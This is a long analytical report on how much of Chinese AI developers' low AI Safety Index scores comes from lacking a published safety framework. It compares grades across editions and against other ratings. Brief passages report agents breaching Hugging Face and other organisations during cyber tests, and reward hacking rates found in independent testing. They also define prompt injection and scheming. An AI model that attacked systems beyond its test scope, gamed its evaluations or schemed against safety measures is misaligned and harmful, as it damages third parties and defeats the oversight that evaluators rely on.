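The framework domain's share fell mainly because the gaps in other domains grew. Alibaba Cloud's move from an F to a D- narrowed the framework gap by only 0.20. If that gap had stayed at 2.07, the domain's share would still have fallen to 20% in the summer.

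No Chinese developer lost most of its marks for the missing framework, which averaging three companies on each side could have hidden. The framework domain accounts for between 16% and 21% of the summer gap in each of the nine pairings of a leading developer with a Chinese one. The share is lowest for Google DeepMind against Z.ai and highest for OpenAI against DeepSeek.

If all six domains contributed equally to the Chinese developers' shortfall, each would account for 17% of it. Their gap on frameworks in the summer was therefore about average among the six.

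### What the letters hide

The institute publishes a letter grade for each domain but a numerical score only for each company overall. The shares above use the lowest value for each letter, so a C+ counts as 2.3 even if the reviewers' grades averaged 2.6.

Like the overall grades, the domain letters suggest that the institute rounds down. If it does, the average of a company's six domain letters, each counted at its lowest value, should never be higher than its published overall score. The average is lower for all eight companies in the winter and all nine in the summer. If the institute rounded to the nearest letter, some of these averages would probably be above the published score, especially for the leading three companies, which have no Fs.

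An F is the least precise grade here, because it covers a range of 0.7 points, while the other letters cover 0.3 or 0.4. Half of the Chinese developers' 18 summer grades are Fs. Converting each letter to the lowest score in its range therefore understates their scores more than those of the leading three, and gives an overall gap of 1.71 points, compared with 1.58 using the published scores.

The published scores also limit how far off the framework share could be. In the summer, the leading three's true average in this domain was between 2.33 and 2.67, and the Chinese developers' was between 0.47 and 0.90. The true gap was therefore 1.43 to 2.20 points. Dividing by six gives 0.24 to 0.37 points of overall score, or 15% to 23% of the published gap.

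The same calculation for the winter gives 19% to 31%. The true shares would fall at either end of these ranges only if the hidden decimals were as high as possible for one group and as low as possible for the other. That is unlikely, so the shares are probably closer to the middle.

The strong claim requires a effect of 0.79 points, but the direct effect is at most 0.37 points in the summer range. Indirect effects on the other five domains would have to supply at least the remaining 0.42 points, which is 35% of the gap in those domains. That share rises to about 41% if the direct effect is at the bottom of its range.

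### Rescoring the summer index

There are several ways to ask what the missing framework cost, and they give quite different answers.

The first recalculation leaves out the framework domain and averages the other five. Using the letter grades, the gap would fall by only 2%, from 1.71 to 1.67. Using the published scores, it would be between 1.45 and 1.61, compared with 1.58 now, so it might grow slightly.

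Removing the framework domain narrows the gap only a little, even though the domain accounts for 18% of it, because each of the other five domains then counts for a fifth of the overall score instead of a sixth. Removing a domain narrows the overall gap only if the gap in that domain is larger than the average gap in the others. The framework gap is 1.87, slightly above the average of 1.67 for the other five.

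Removing Risk Assessment would help the Chinese developers more, narrowing the letter-based gap to 1.59. Removing Current Harms would hurt them, widening the gap to 1.87. In the winter edition, removing the framework domain would have narrowed the gap by 11%, from 1.33 to 1.19.

The next table instead keeps the domain and gives the Chinese developers one of three better grades in it: the D that xAI got for its thin framework, the leading three's average of 2.33, or an A+, which no company has earned. The columns for these grades show the highest score each developer could reach, because they assume that its current letter grade stands for a score with no extra decimals. The column without the domain shows a range because those decimals are unknown.

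| Developer | Published score | Without the domain | With a D | With the leaders' average | With an A+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.86–0.92 | 0.93 | 1.15 | 1.48 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.84–0.90 | 0.92 | 1.14 | 1.47 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.42–0.56 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 1.19 |
| Average of the three | 0.74 | 0.71–0.79 | 0.83 | 1.05 | 1.38 |

Without the framework domain, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud would still have a D- overall, and DeepSeek would still have an F. Only Western developers' letter grades could change. Meta would drop from a D+ to a D, and Google DeepMind would probably drop from a C to a C-.

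Giving every Chinese developer a D for frameworks would not change any of their overall letter grades either, and would close only about 5% of the gap. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud would gain very little because their framework grades were already one step below a D.

Frameworks as good as those of the three leading developers would close 18% of the gap calculated from letter grades, or about 20% of the published gap. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud would rise to a D, and DeepSeek to a D-. All three would still score below Meta's 1.32.

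The A+ column shows the most that any framework could do through this domain. DeepSeek, which scored zero in the domain, would gain the full 0.72 points and reach 1.19. If all three developers published frameworks that the panel graded A+, their average on the summer grades would be 1.38, still well below Google DeepMind's 2.01. That would close about 41% of the published gap.

Of these measures, the leaders' average is the best for estimating how much of the present gap is due to the missing frameworks, since the comparison is with companies that have relatively good ones. For a Chinese developer deciding whether to publish a framework, the D is a more realistic guide to what a first attempt might earn, and a short policy can't be relied on to close a fifth of the gap.

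The same arithmetic gives an idea of how DeepSeek's December policy could affect its overall grade. DeepSeek needs another 0.23 points for an overall D-. If its other grades stay the same, its score in the framework domain would have to rise by about 1.4, to somewhere between 1.4 and 2.1 depending on the exact score behind its current F. That is at least a D+ and possibly a C. The policy could plausibly earn a C, the grade for a basic framework, but it could also get a D, which would leave the overall F in place.

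### Would a different weighting change the answer?

The institute weights the six domains equally, so frameworks count for a sixth of the score. Other weights would be defensible, and someone who thinks frameworks are the most important part of AI safety might want them to count for more. How much would the framework domain have to count to explain half the gap?

The framework domain would account for half of the overall gap if its weight times its gap equaled the combined weight of the other five domains times their average gap. For the summer, the gaps are 1.87 and 1.67, so the framework domain would need a weight of 47%, compared with its actual 17%. The institute would have to give it nearly as much weight as everything else combined, including benchmark results, tests for dangerous capabilities and protection for whistleblowers.

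For the winter, the weight needed is about 36%, because the gaps in the other domains were smaller then. Allowing for rounding, it could be anywhere from 40% to 53% in the summer and from 31% to 46% in the winter. Even the lowest of these figures is almost twice the actual weight. If the framework domain counted for a third of the grade, which would place a high value on written policies, it would still explain only about 36% of the gap based on the summer letter grades.

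Changing the type of average could matter more. With an ordinary average, a company can make up for a failing grade in one domain with good grades in others. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* also tested a geometric average, which penalizes uneven results. For six domains, this means multiplying the six scores and taking the sixth root, so a single zero makes the overall score zero.

With an F counted as zero, this rule would give all three Chinese developers an overall score of zero even if they had an A+ for their frameworks, because all three have Fs in Risk Assessment and Existential Safety. The rule is too harsh to be a good way to grade companies, but under it the missing framework matters less, even for DeepSeek, which got an F for it.

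### Why the gap grew between editions

The average score of the three Chinese developers fell from 1.04 in the winter to 0.74 in the summer. The average of the leading three barely changed, from 2.35 to 2.32, so the gap grew from 1.31 to 1.58 points. None of the Chinese developers had a framework in either edition, so the lack of one cannot explain the change unless the panel began to penalize it more heavily.

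The panel raised the Chinese average in the framework domain from 0.23 to 0.47, calculated from letter grades. The average fell in Risk Assessment (from 1.10 to 0), Governance & Accountability (from 1.10 to 0.23) and Information Sharing (from 1.57 to 0.90).

DeepSeek's score fell the most, from 1.02 to 0.47. Its framework grade was an F both times, and changes within the F range could explain at most 0.12 of the 0.55-point drop.

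Changes to the index are a possible but weak explanation. The institute kept all 35 indicators from the winter index and added two, on safety incidents and military use. Both new indicators are in the Current Harms domain, where the Chinese average rose.

The panel also changed slightly, with Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT and Jessica Newman of Berkeley leaving and Robert Trager joining. If the new panel had been stricter with everyone, it should have marked down the leading three as well. It may have been stricter only with companies that publish little, which would hurt the Chinese developers and hardly affect the leaders. xAI's score fell by 0.52 even though it had a framework, which would fit that explanation.

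An earlier edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025), shows that the Chinese scores can move just as much in the other direction. It graded Z.ai and DeepSeek, but not Alibaba Cloud.

| | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading three, average | 2.17 | 2.35 | 2.32 |
| Z.ai | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Gap between the leading three and these two | 1.67 | 1.28 | 1.64 |

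DeepSeek gained 0.65 points between the first two editions without publishing a framework. A framework as good as Anthropic's, which received a B-, would have added at most 0.45 points through the framework domain in Summer 2026.

Some of that earlier rise may have come from changes in the institute's methods. In the winter edition, the Future of Life Institute gave reviewers summaries of Chinese regulation for the first time, and reviewers praised several practices that Chinese law requires, such as labeling AI-generated content and reporting incidents. Sharon Li and Yi Zeng also joined the panel. The institute replaced two one-off tests of how well models resist attack with a set of benchmarks from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, and added three indicators on voluntary commitments.

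The institute kept the regulatory summaries in the next edition, so their introduction cannot explain why the scores fell again. The companies' own disclosures are a better explanation. In the winter, the institute praised Z.ai for letting outside evaluators publish their results uncensored, and DeepSeek because its employees had become more willing to talk about frontier risks. In the summer, it still called Z.ai more transparent than its Chinese peers, but listed no progress for DeepSeek.

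The Chinese average fell most in Risk Assessment, where developers have to earn their grade again with each new flagship model. A company that published some tests for its last model can drop from a D to an F if it publishes none for the next.

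## What publishing a framework did for other developers

xAI and Meta had no framework at the end of 2024 and have one now, so their grades before and after are a rough test of what a framework is worth. Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, makes a useful comparison because every edition of the index has graded it and it has never published one.

### Scores before and after publication

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2024*, the first edition, graded six companies in December 2024. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI already had frameworks and took the top three places. Zhipu scored highest of the three companies without one, with 1.11 points, only 0.21 behind OpenAI and well ahead of xAI and Meta.

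Meta published the first version of its framework in early 2025, and xAI published a draft around the same time.

| Overall score | December 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading three, average | 1.67 | 2.17 | 2.35 | 2.32 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |

By Summer 2025 xAI had gained 0.48 points and Meta 0.41, while Zhipu had lost 0.49. The leading three, which had published their frameworks before the first edition came out, gained 0.50 points over the same months, so whatever raised their scores could have raised xAI's and Meta's too. This weakens what would otherwise be good evidence for the strong claim. The institute had also revised its indicators in the meantime, which may account for some of these changes.

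Half a year later Zhipu, now Z.ai, had recovered all its lost ground without publishing a framework. In Winter 2025 xAI, Z.ai and Meta were within 0.07 points of each other, so nobody could have told from the scores which one lacked a framework. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) grouped Meta and xAI with DeepSeek as companies with some of the worst grades possible, although only DeepSeek lacked a framework.

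After publishing frameworks, both companies went from an F in the framework domain in December 2024 to a D+ in Winter 2025. The estimated direct effect on each company's overall score is about 0.22 points, or between 0.10 and 0.28 allowing for hidden decimals. That is about half of what each company gained over that year.

An indirect effect would show up in the other domains, so the next table compares each company's first set of grades with its latest.

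| | xAI, 2024 | xAI, 2026 | Meta, 2024 | Meta, 2026 | Z.ai, 2024 | Z.ai, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | F | D- | D+ | D+ | D+ | F |
| Current Harms | D | F | D | D- | D+ | C- |
| Safety Frameworks | F | D | F | C- | F | D- |
| Existential Safety | F | F | F | F | F | F |
| Governance & Accountability | F | F | D- | D+ | D | F |
| Information Sharing | C | D | F | D+ | C | D |

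Any indirect effect of publishing a framework should be clearest in Risk Assessment, which grades the kind of tests that developers commit to in a framework. xAI improved slightly there after publishing its framework. Meta got a D+ both before and after publishing one.

The Summer 2026 grades seem to support the strong claim more. All five developers with a framework passed Risk Assessment, and all four without one got an F. No other domain divides the companies so cleanly. However, all three Chinese developers had passed Risk Assessment half a year earlier, when they had no frameworks either, so a company can publish tests without having promised to. Perhaps a framework does less to get a company to start publishing tests than to make it awkward to stop. That would fit both Meta's steady grade and the three Chinese developers' lower grades.

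Even if frameworks explained the whole gap between the leading three and the three Chinese developers in both Risk Assessment and the framework domain, that would account for only 41% of the overall gap on the Summer 2026 letter grades. The strong claim would also need evidence that frameworks raise grades in the other four domains, and the before-and-after grades offer little. In each of those domains, xAI either stayed at an F or got worse. Meta improved in two of them, but its leadership also changed in that period.

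### Why xAI fell and Meta rose

In Summer 2026 xAI scored 0.65, below Z.ai at 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud at 0.87. It did better than both in the framework domain and in Risk Assessment, which together gained it about 0.17 points on them. But it lost about 0.28 points to them in Current Harms, where it got an F and they each got a C-.

The Future of Life Institute reports that reviewers criticised xAI over the mass generation of child sexual abuse material and over people using its Grok model to make nude images of others, including minors. xAI's framework sets its thresholds for weapons of mass destruction, cyberterrorism and loss of control. The company could have followed it perfectly and still had this scandal and received the same F.

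xAI's one-step slip in the framework domain explains only about 0.05 of the 0.52 points it lost between the winter and the summer. Its grade in Governance & Accountability went from a D to an F. Reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team, and xAI failed to answer the institute's survey for the first time since the index began. Having a framework did not stop the company from becoming less open.

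Expanding its framework raised Meta's overall score a little. In April 2026 Meta published a longer version, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which added loss of control to the risks it covers and benchmark scores that determine when some cyber risks count as high. Meta also promised a preparedness report with each frontier release, setting out its tests, safeguards and reasons for going ahead. Its framework grade rose from a D+ to a C-, which accounts for about 0.07 of the 0.22 points it gained overall, though the true figure could be anywhere from almost nothing to 0.12.

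Information Sharing contributed more. Meta's grade there rose from a D- to a D+, worth about 0.10 points. The new framework may have indirectly caused some of this rise, because in it Meta also promised to publish a specification of how its models should behave. But Meta had not published that specification when the institute collected its evidence. Reviewers noticed that Meta's attitude to the risks of advanced AI changed after a leadership reshuffle. New leaders who took these risks more seriously could have produced both the better framework and the greater openness, in which case the framework did not cause the openness.

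### Mistral and the empty cell

Mistral is the only graded non-Chinese developer without a published framework. It came last, with a D- in Information Sharing and an F in every other domain. Its inclusion makes the Summer 2026 edition slightly more informative than the previous two, because the nine companies now cover three of the four combinations of Chinese or non-Chinese and with or without a framework, up from two.

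| | Framework | No framework |
|---|---|---|
| Not Chinese | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI (average 1.78) | Mistral (0.33) |
| Chinese | None | Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek (average 0.74) |

In the top row, developers with a framework score 1.45 points higher than those without one, which is nearly the whole 1.58-point gap between the leading three and the three Chinese developers. In the right-hand column, Chinese developers score 0.41 points higher than a non-Chinese developer that also has no framework. Taken at face value, these figures would suggest that missing frameworks explain nearly all of the gap and that being Chinese is, if anything, an advantage.

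Both figures depend entirely on Mistral, though. Reviewers also found it the most dismissive of frontier risk of all the companies, and its models did badly on safety benchmarks. The result is very different if we compare Meta and xAI, the two weakest developers with a framework, with Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, the two strongest without one. The first pair averages 0.99 and the second 0.88, a difference of 0.11 points.

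More elaborate statistics would not solve this. No Chinese company in the table has a framework, so the effect of a framework can be measured only among non-Chinese companies, and the effect of being Chinese only among companies without one. The table therefore cannot show what a framework would do for a Chinese company. It might do more than it did for xAI, for example if the panel took it as a sign that the company was willing to go beyond its regulators' demands. It might do less if reviewers doubted that a Chinese company could defy its government's wishes on a release. The leading three also differ from the rest in other ways, such as their longer record of safety research, and nine companies are too few to adjust for all of this.

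The effect of publishing a framework is even harder to separate from the effect of nationality in the two 2025 editions, because every Western company in them had published at least a draft framework and no Chinese company had.

Only the first and latest editions graded any Western companies without a framework. In the first, in December 2024, Zhipu scored higher than xAI and Meta. In the latest, in Summer 2026, all three Chinese developers scored higher than Mistral. These few cases are evidence against the idea that the panel simply marks companies down for being Chinese.

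A missing framework could still be only a symptom of a company's reticence. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) warned that the index grades companies on norms, such as self-governance and information sharing, that are much less prominent in Chinese corporate culture. That would fit this explanation, and the comparison with Mistral can't rule it out, because a French company could be secretive for other reasons.

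If the institute grades DeepSeek again, the company's new policy will put it in the empty cell, with its earlier grades for comparison.

### Do frameworks change what companies do?

A framework could also make a company safer without raising its grades much, or the reverse. If having a framework changes how companies act, the panel has good reason to mark down those without one.

The best recent evidence that frameworks affect how developers act is OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. If a model reaches High, OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse before deploying it. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

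On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* that the company paused internal Astra work that did not meet stricter controls. OpenAI writes in *Path to Astra* that on 1 September it classified Astra as its first model at the Critical level. It began releasing the model two days later but limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. The public version refuses advanced requests for help with cyberattacks.

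OpenAI had named the threshold in advance, reported that a model might have reached it, and then restricted that model, which is how a framework is supposed to work. Because the policy was public, outsiders could also compare what OpenAI did with what it had promised.

It is harder to say that OpenAI acted because of the framework, since an incident in July might have made any company more careful, whatever its policy. During a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

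OpenAI was also under pressure from the US government. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI had limited the preview of an earlier model, GPT-5.6, to trusted partners at the government's request, so that officials could assess its capabilities. The government had earlier directed Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 over their cyber capabilities. In both cases the restrictions came from the government, while the companies' own frameworks had either permitted wider access or left the companies free to choose it.

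The Hugging Face attack also shows that a serious incident can happen at a company that has had a framework for years. Anthropic also disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cyber tests, according to Anadolu Agency. These incidents are weaker evidence against frameworks than they first appear, because frameworks are meant to prevent much larger disasters. But both happened during evaluations, which frameworks require more of. A company could follow its testing policy and still do damage if the policy didn't adequately cover how to contain the tests.

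Security is another area where the frameworks have fallen short. The research organisation RAND has a five-level scale for how well a company protects its models from theft. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below level 3, which is too low to stop skilled hackers working for a government. Google DeepMind's framework recommends level 4 for a model that could automate AI research.

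Anthropic had admitted the security weakness in its August risk report. It publishes such reports because its framework requires one every three to six months. The framework seems to have improved outsiders' knowledge of Anthropic's security without yet making that security good enough. The disclosure would help with a grade, since the panel relies mainly on public evidence, but it would not deter theft.

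Test results for the models themselves are also mixed. In December 2026 the safety startup Gray Swan published independent tests, including one for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8% of the time, xAI's Grok 4.7 50.9%, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. All three companies have frameworks. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon also did best of all models at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the material a model reads. Google DeepMind's framework thus covers a model with one of the best results and another with one of the worst. Reward hacking is not the main concern of these frameworks, so the results are weak evidence of whether they prevent catastrophes, but they do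 suggest that having a framework is a poor guide to how a company's models behave in general.

### The withdrawn promises to pause

The strongest commitment a framework can contain is a promise to stop. Four of the five developers with frameworks had made some version of that promise, and the Future of Life Institute found that all four had weakened or dropped it.

| Developer | Earlier promise | Later policy |
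|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its safety procedures could not keep up (2023) | Delay as needed, but only while it believes it has a significant lead (February 2026) |
| OpenAI | Deploy only models whose risk was medium or below after safeguards | Halt development at Critical until it has specified safeguards, with room to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones (April 2025) |
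| Google DeepMind | Put further deployment or development on hold (first version) | No commitment to pause (versions 3.0 and 3.1) |
| Meta | Stop development at its Critical level, and do not release at its High level | Continue development or deployment with safeguards (April 2026) |

xAI is the fifth. It never tied its thresholds to a halt, which is partly why reviewers called them "effectively non-binding".

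Anthropic justified the change by arguing that catastrophic risk depends on what several developers do. If one careful company stops and the others carry on, companies that take fewer precautions will lead the field, and the world may be no safer. This argument is serious and may be right, but every company can make it. A reviewer quoted by the institute said that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the panel feared a race to the bottom in which each developer waits for the others to stop first. Axios takes the report to mean that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have replaced it with anything durable.

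OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its requirements in response to a competitor only if it says so publicly, the overall risk of severe harm does not increase, and its own safeguards remain more protective than the competitor's. OpenAI itself judges whether it meets these conditions, but some obligations remain however reckless the competitor is.

These changes also have a more favourable interpretation. Companies would have had no reason to remove promises they could ignore without consequence, so the old promises must have constrained them somewhat, if only because breaking them would have been embarrassing. The changes were also public, so anyone can read the successive versions of Google DeepMind's policy and see that the hold on deployment was a promise in the first, a possibility in the second and absent from the third. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had no published promises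 of this kind to withdraw, so outsiders would have had a harder time noticing if these companies became less cautious over the same period.

Anthropic's framework grade rose from a C+ to a B- in the edition after it gave up its commitment to pause unilaterally, and Meta's rose from a D+ to a C- after it deleted its only firm commitment to halt. Both companies had added a lot of detail. Anthropic, for instance, now has an outside party check about once a year whether it has followed its own procedures. Reviewers criticized the loss of these commitments but, on average, still graded the longer documents higher. A Chinese developer could therefore earn a respectable framework grade without promising to pause or halt.

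Calls to slow down are now being made outside the frameworks. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that the industry must improve its models more slowly. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* reports that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI endorsed it, and that the companies kept launching products in early October. Amodei's proposals included outside evaluators with the same kind of access as employees, common safety standards and international coordination. These would address the competition problem more directly than another revision of one company's policy, but a single framework cannot deliver any of them.

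### Laws that require a framework

Publishing a framework is no longer purely voluntary for American developers. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework, review it at least once a year, and publish any materially changed version, with a justification, within 30 days of the change. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar requirements. Illinois's SB 315 adds a yearly audit by an independent third party.

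The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they are meeting their duties under the EU's AI Act. Signatories commit to keeping an up-to-date framework, setting measurable thresholds for acceptable risk and basing release decisions on them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign.

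All five companies had published at least a draft framework before California passed SB 53 in September 2025, so these laws can't explain why the first frameworks appeared. But they help explain why the documents have grown, since the Future of Life Institute notes that the five companies published fuller versions as American and European deadlines approached. The laws also stop a large American developer from simply withdrawing its framework. By 2026, then, having a framework was weaker evidence that Meta or xAI cared about safety than it would have been two years earlier.

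Requiring developers to comply with their own frameworks could lead them to make vaguer promises. Under SB 53, a company that breaks a promise to pause now risks a penalty as well as embarrassment, which gives its lawyers a reason to avoid specific commitments. Anthropic dropped its unilateral pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect. It gave competition as the reason, and OpenAI had loosened its own policy before the law existed, so the law is at most part of the explanation.

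Mistral signed the EU code and the Seoul commitments but still hasn't published a framework, which shows the limits of the European approach. Under the code, companies send most of their safety documentation to the EU's AI Office, so Mistral may have given regulators documents that the panel has never seen.

Some of these laws could also apply to Chinese developers. California's SB 53 does not exempt foreign companies. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it requires those with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, including their affiliates' revenue, to publish a framework. Alibaba Cloud easily exceeds the revenue threshold because it belongs to the Alibaba group. Z.ai and DeepSeek are much smaller and probably do not. There is no public confirmation that any of the three has trained a model above the computing threshold,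 and Californian officials would find this difficult to check if a company releases little information about its training. New York's law uses similar thresholds for models that companies develop or deploy in the state.

The EU's AI Act has the clearest reach because it applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Makers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks, even if they release the weights openly. But the Act does not require them to publish a framework, and the code that says what a framework should contain binds only those who sign it. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had taken no public position on the code by June 2026.

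## How other ratings weight the document

The framework domain counts for a sixth of the overall grade in the AI Safety Index, but other groups that rate AI developers weight frameworks very differently. SaferAI, which supplied the index's framework indicators, grades only the framework in its own ratings. AI Lab Watch (2025), a scorecard that Zach Stein-Perlman maintained until September 2025, has no category for frameworks. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) awards up to 100 points for what developers disclose, with only one point for risk thresholds.

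If missing frameworks explained most of the gap, Chinese developers should score close to the leading three in ratings that give the document little weight. DeepSeek is the best test because it is the only one of the three Chinese developers that appears in both AI Lab Watch and the transparency index.

| Rating | Weight of the framework | DeepSeek | Leading developers, average | DeepSeek as a share of that average |
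|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI, December 2025 | 100% | Left out | 29% | None |
| AI Safety Index, Summer 2025 | 17% | 0.37 | 2.17 | 17% |
| AI Safety Index, Winter 2025 | 17% | 1.02 | 2.35 | 43% |
| Transparency index, December 2025 | 1% | 32 | About 40 | About 80% |
| AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | No category | 1% | 22% | About 5% |

The transparency index average covers Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Amazon, and is calculated from published group averages. The other averages cover the leading three.

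Two of the ratings give the framework almost no weight. DeepSeek comes closest to the leaders in one of them and is furthest behind in the other, so the weight a rating gives the framework is a poor guide to how DeepSeek will do in it.

### When the framework is the whole grade

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by SaferAI's researchers, compares twelve frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It uses 65 weighted criteria under the same four headings as the index's indicators, and each heading is worth a quarter of the score. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention and 100% on one it meets to the highest possible standard. A firm promise scores higher than a statement that the company "may consider" doing something.

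Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers say such low scores may be natural in a young field, since they deliberately used a standard that other industries took decades to reach.

The raters left out DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai instead of giving them zero. They list Z.ai among six companies that signed the Seoul commitments and then published no framework. Two other Chinese developers, 01.AI and MiniMax, are also on that list, so calling Z.ai the only Chinese frontier company to sign requires a narrow definition of "frontier". Oddly, the omissions mean that Cohere has a public score of 8% for its weak framework, while DeepSeek, which had written none, has no score.

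On SaferAI's scale, a company with no framework would get zero on all 65 criteria. The gap between the leading three and the Chinese developers would then be 29 percentage points, and the missing document would explain all of it. This follows from how the scale is built, so it isn't evidence for the strong claim. But the choice of rating matters to a company deciding whether to publish a framework. One as thin as xAI's would close 55% of the gap on SaferAI's scale, whereas a D in the framework domain would close only about 5% of the gap in the AI Safety Index.

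DeepSeek's December 2026 policy would probably earn a modest score. The researchers criticise companies that measure risk relative to their competitors, as DeepSeek does, because the whole industry could then lower its standards together. DeepSeek's ethics committee would help its score for risk governance, where the median is only 20%. Its overall score might be near the median of 18%, but that is a guess.

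Rating only the document can also produce an unfamiliar ranking. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) gives SaferAI's marks for five developers as of July 2025. Anthropic came last under this heading with 26%, behind xAI's 31%. The main reason was the criterion on setting a risk tolerance, which makes up 35% of the heading's score. xAI had put numbers on the harm it would accept and got 57%, while Anthropic got 7%.

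In the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025), Anthropic scored 28% and xAI 5%, the reverse of their order under the heading discussed above. A fifth of the marks are for looking for unknown risks, and the best score on that part was OpenAI's 3%. A Chinese developer could therefore ignore that part of a framework and lose almost no marks relative to the leaders.

### When it counts for almost nothing

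AI Lab Watch grades what companies do about extreme risks. The last column below, calculated for this report, shows how much each category contributes to the gap between the top three companies and DeepSeek.

| Category | Weight | Leading three, average | DeepSeek | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 35% | 0% | 46% |
| Preventing scheming | 21% | 4% | 2% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 54% | 8% | 31% |
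| Preventing misuse | 12% | 7% | 0% | 4% |
| Preparing for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 0% | 2% |
| Sharing information on risks | 8% | 27% | 0% | 10% |
| Planning | 6% | 13% | 0% | 4% |

The category with the second-highest weight covers scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developer's aims while working around safety measures to gain power. Hardly any company had done much about scheming, so the category barely affects the gap.

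Planning is the category closest to assessing frameworks, since it covers whether a company has prepared for dangerous capabilities to appear soon. OpenAI got 0% for it despite having the Preparedness Framework, so a published policy does not earn these marks by itself. Even if the whole category counted as a direct effect of the missing document, it would explain only 4% of DeepSeek's shortfall.

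The strong claim would then depend on risk assessment, where a framework might have led DeepSeek to run and publish more tests. If the missing framework caused the entire gap in both planning and risk assessment, it would explain half of the total gap. An effect that large is hard to believe, because Meta, Microsoft and xAI had all published at least a draft framework by July 2025 and each got 1% for risk assessment. Their overall scores were 5%, 3% and 3%, much closer to DeepSeek's 1% than to Google DeepMind's 21%.

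In the last version of the scorecard, Stein-Perlman raised Meta and xAI to 6% for risk assessment. xAI published its final framework in August, so the framework may have had a small indirect effect on its score. But Meta's score rose as much, although its framework was already months old, and Microsoft's stayed at 1%.

Nearly a third of the gap comes from safety research. DeepSeek could write an excellent framework and still publish no research that helps other companies make their models safer.

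AI Lab Watch's scores can also be used to test Mistral's complaint that safety ratings penalise open-weight developers. Two of its categories fit such developers badly: preventing misuse, which covers models that a company runs on its own servers, and extreme security, which includes protecting the model weights that open-weight developers release. Together these categories make up 24% of the overall score, but they account for only about 6% of the gap because the leading three scored so poorly in them.

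The Foundation Model Transparency Index instead measures how much a developer tells the public. It has 34 indicators on what went into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 on the model and its release, and 36 on its use afterwards. Besides the point for risk thresholds, a framework might help a developer earn points for describing its protections against theft of the model or the body that reviews a model before release. All the indicators on risks, mitigations, accountability, thresholds and release stages add up to only 15 out of 100, and several of these require information that a framework would not contain, such as test results.

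In *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26, against an average of 41 for all 13 companies. The two Chinese developers average about 11 points less than Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Amazon. If all four of these had earned the point for risk thresholds and neither Chinese company had, that would explain one of the 11 points.

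xAI had finished its framework months earlier but scored 14, tied with the image-generation company Midjourney for last place. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs took the top three places, with 95 points for IBM, and none of them is among the twelve companies whose frameworks SaferAI rated. These three sell mainly to businesses, which may demand more information from a supplier, and they don't compete with OpenAI for the most capable model. Still, their scores show that a company can be very open without a frontier safety framework.

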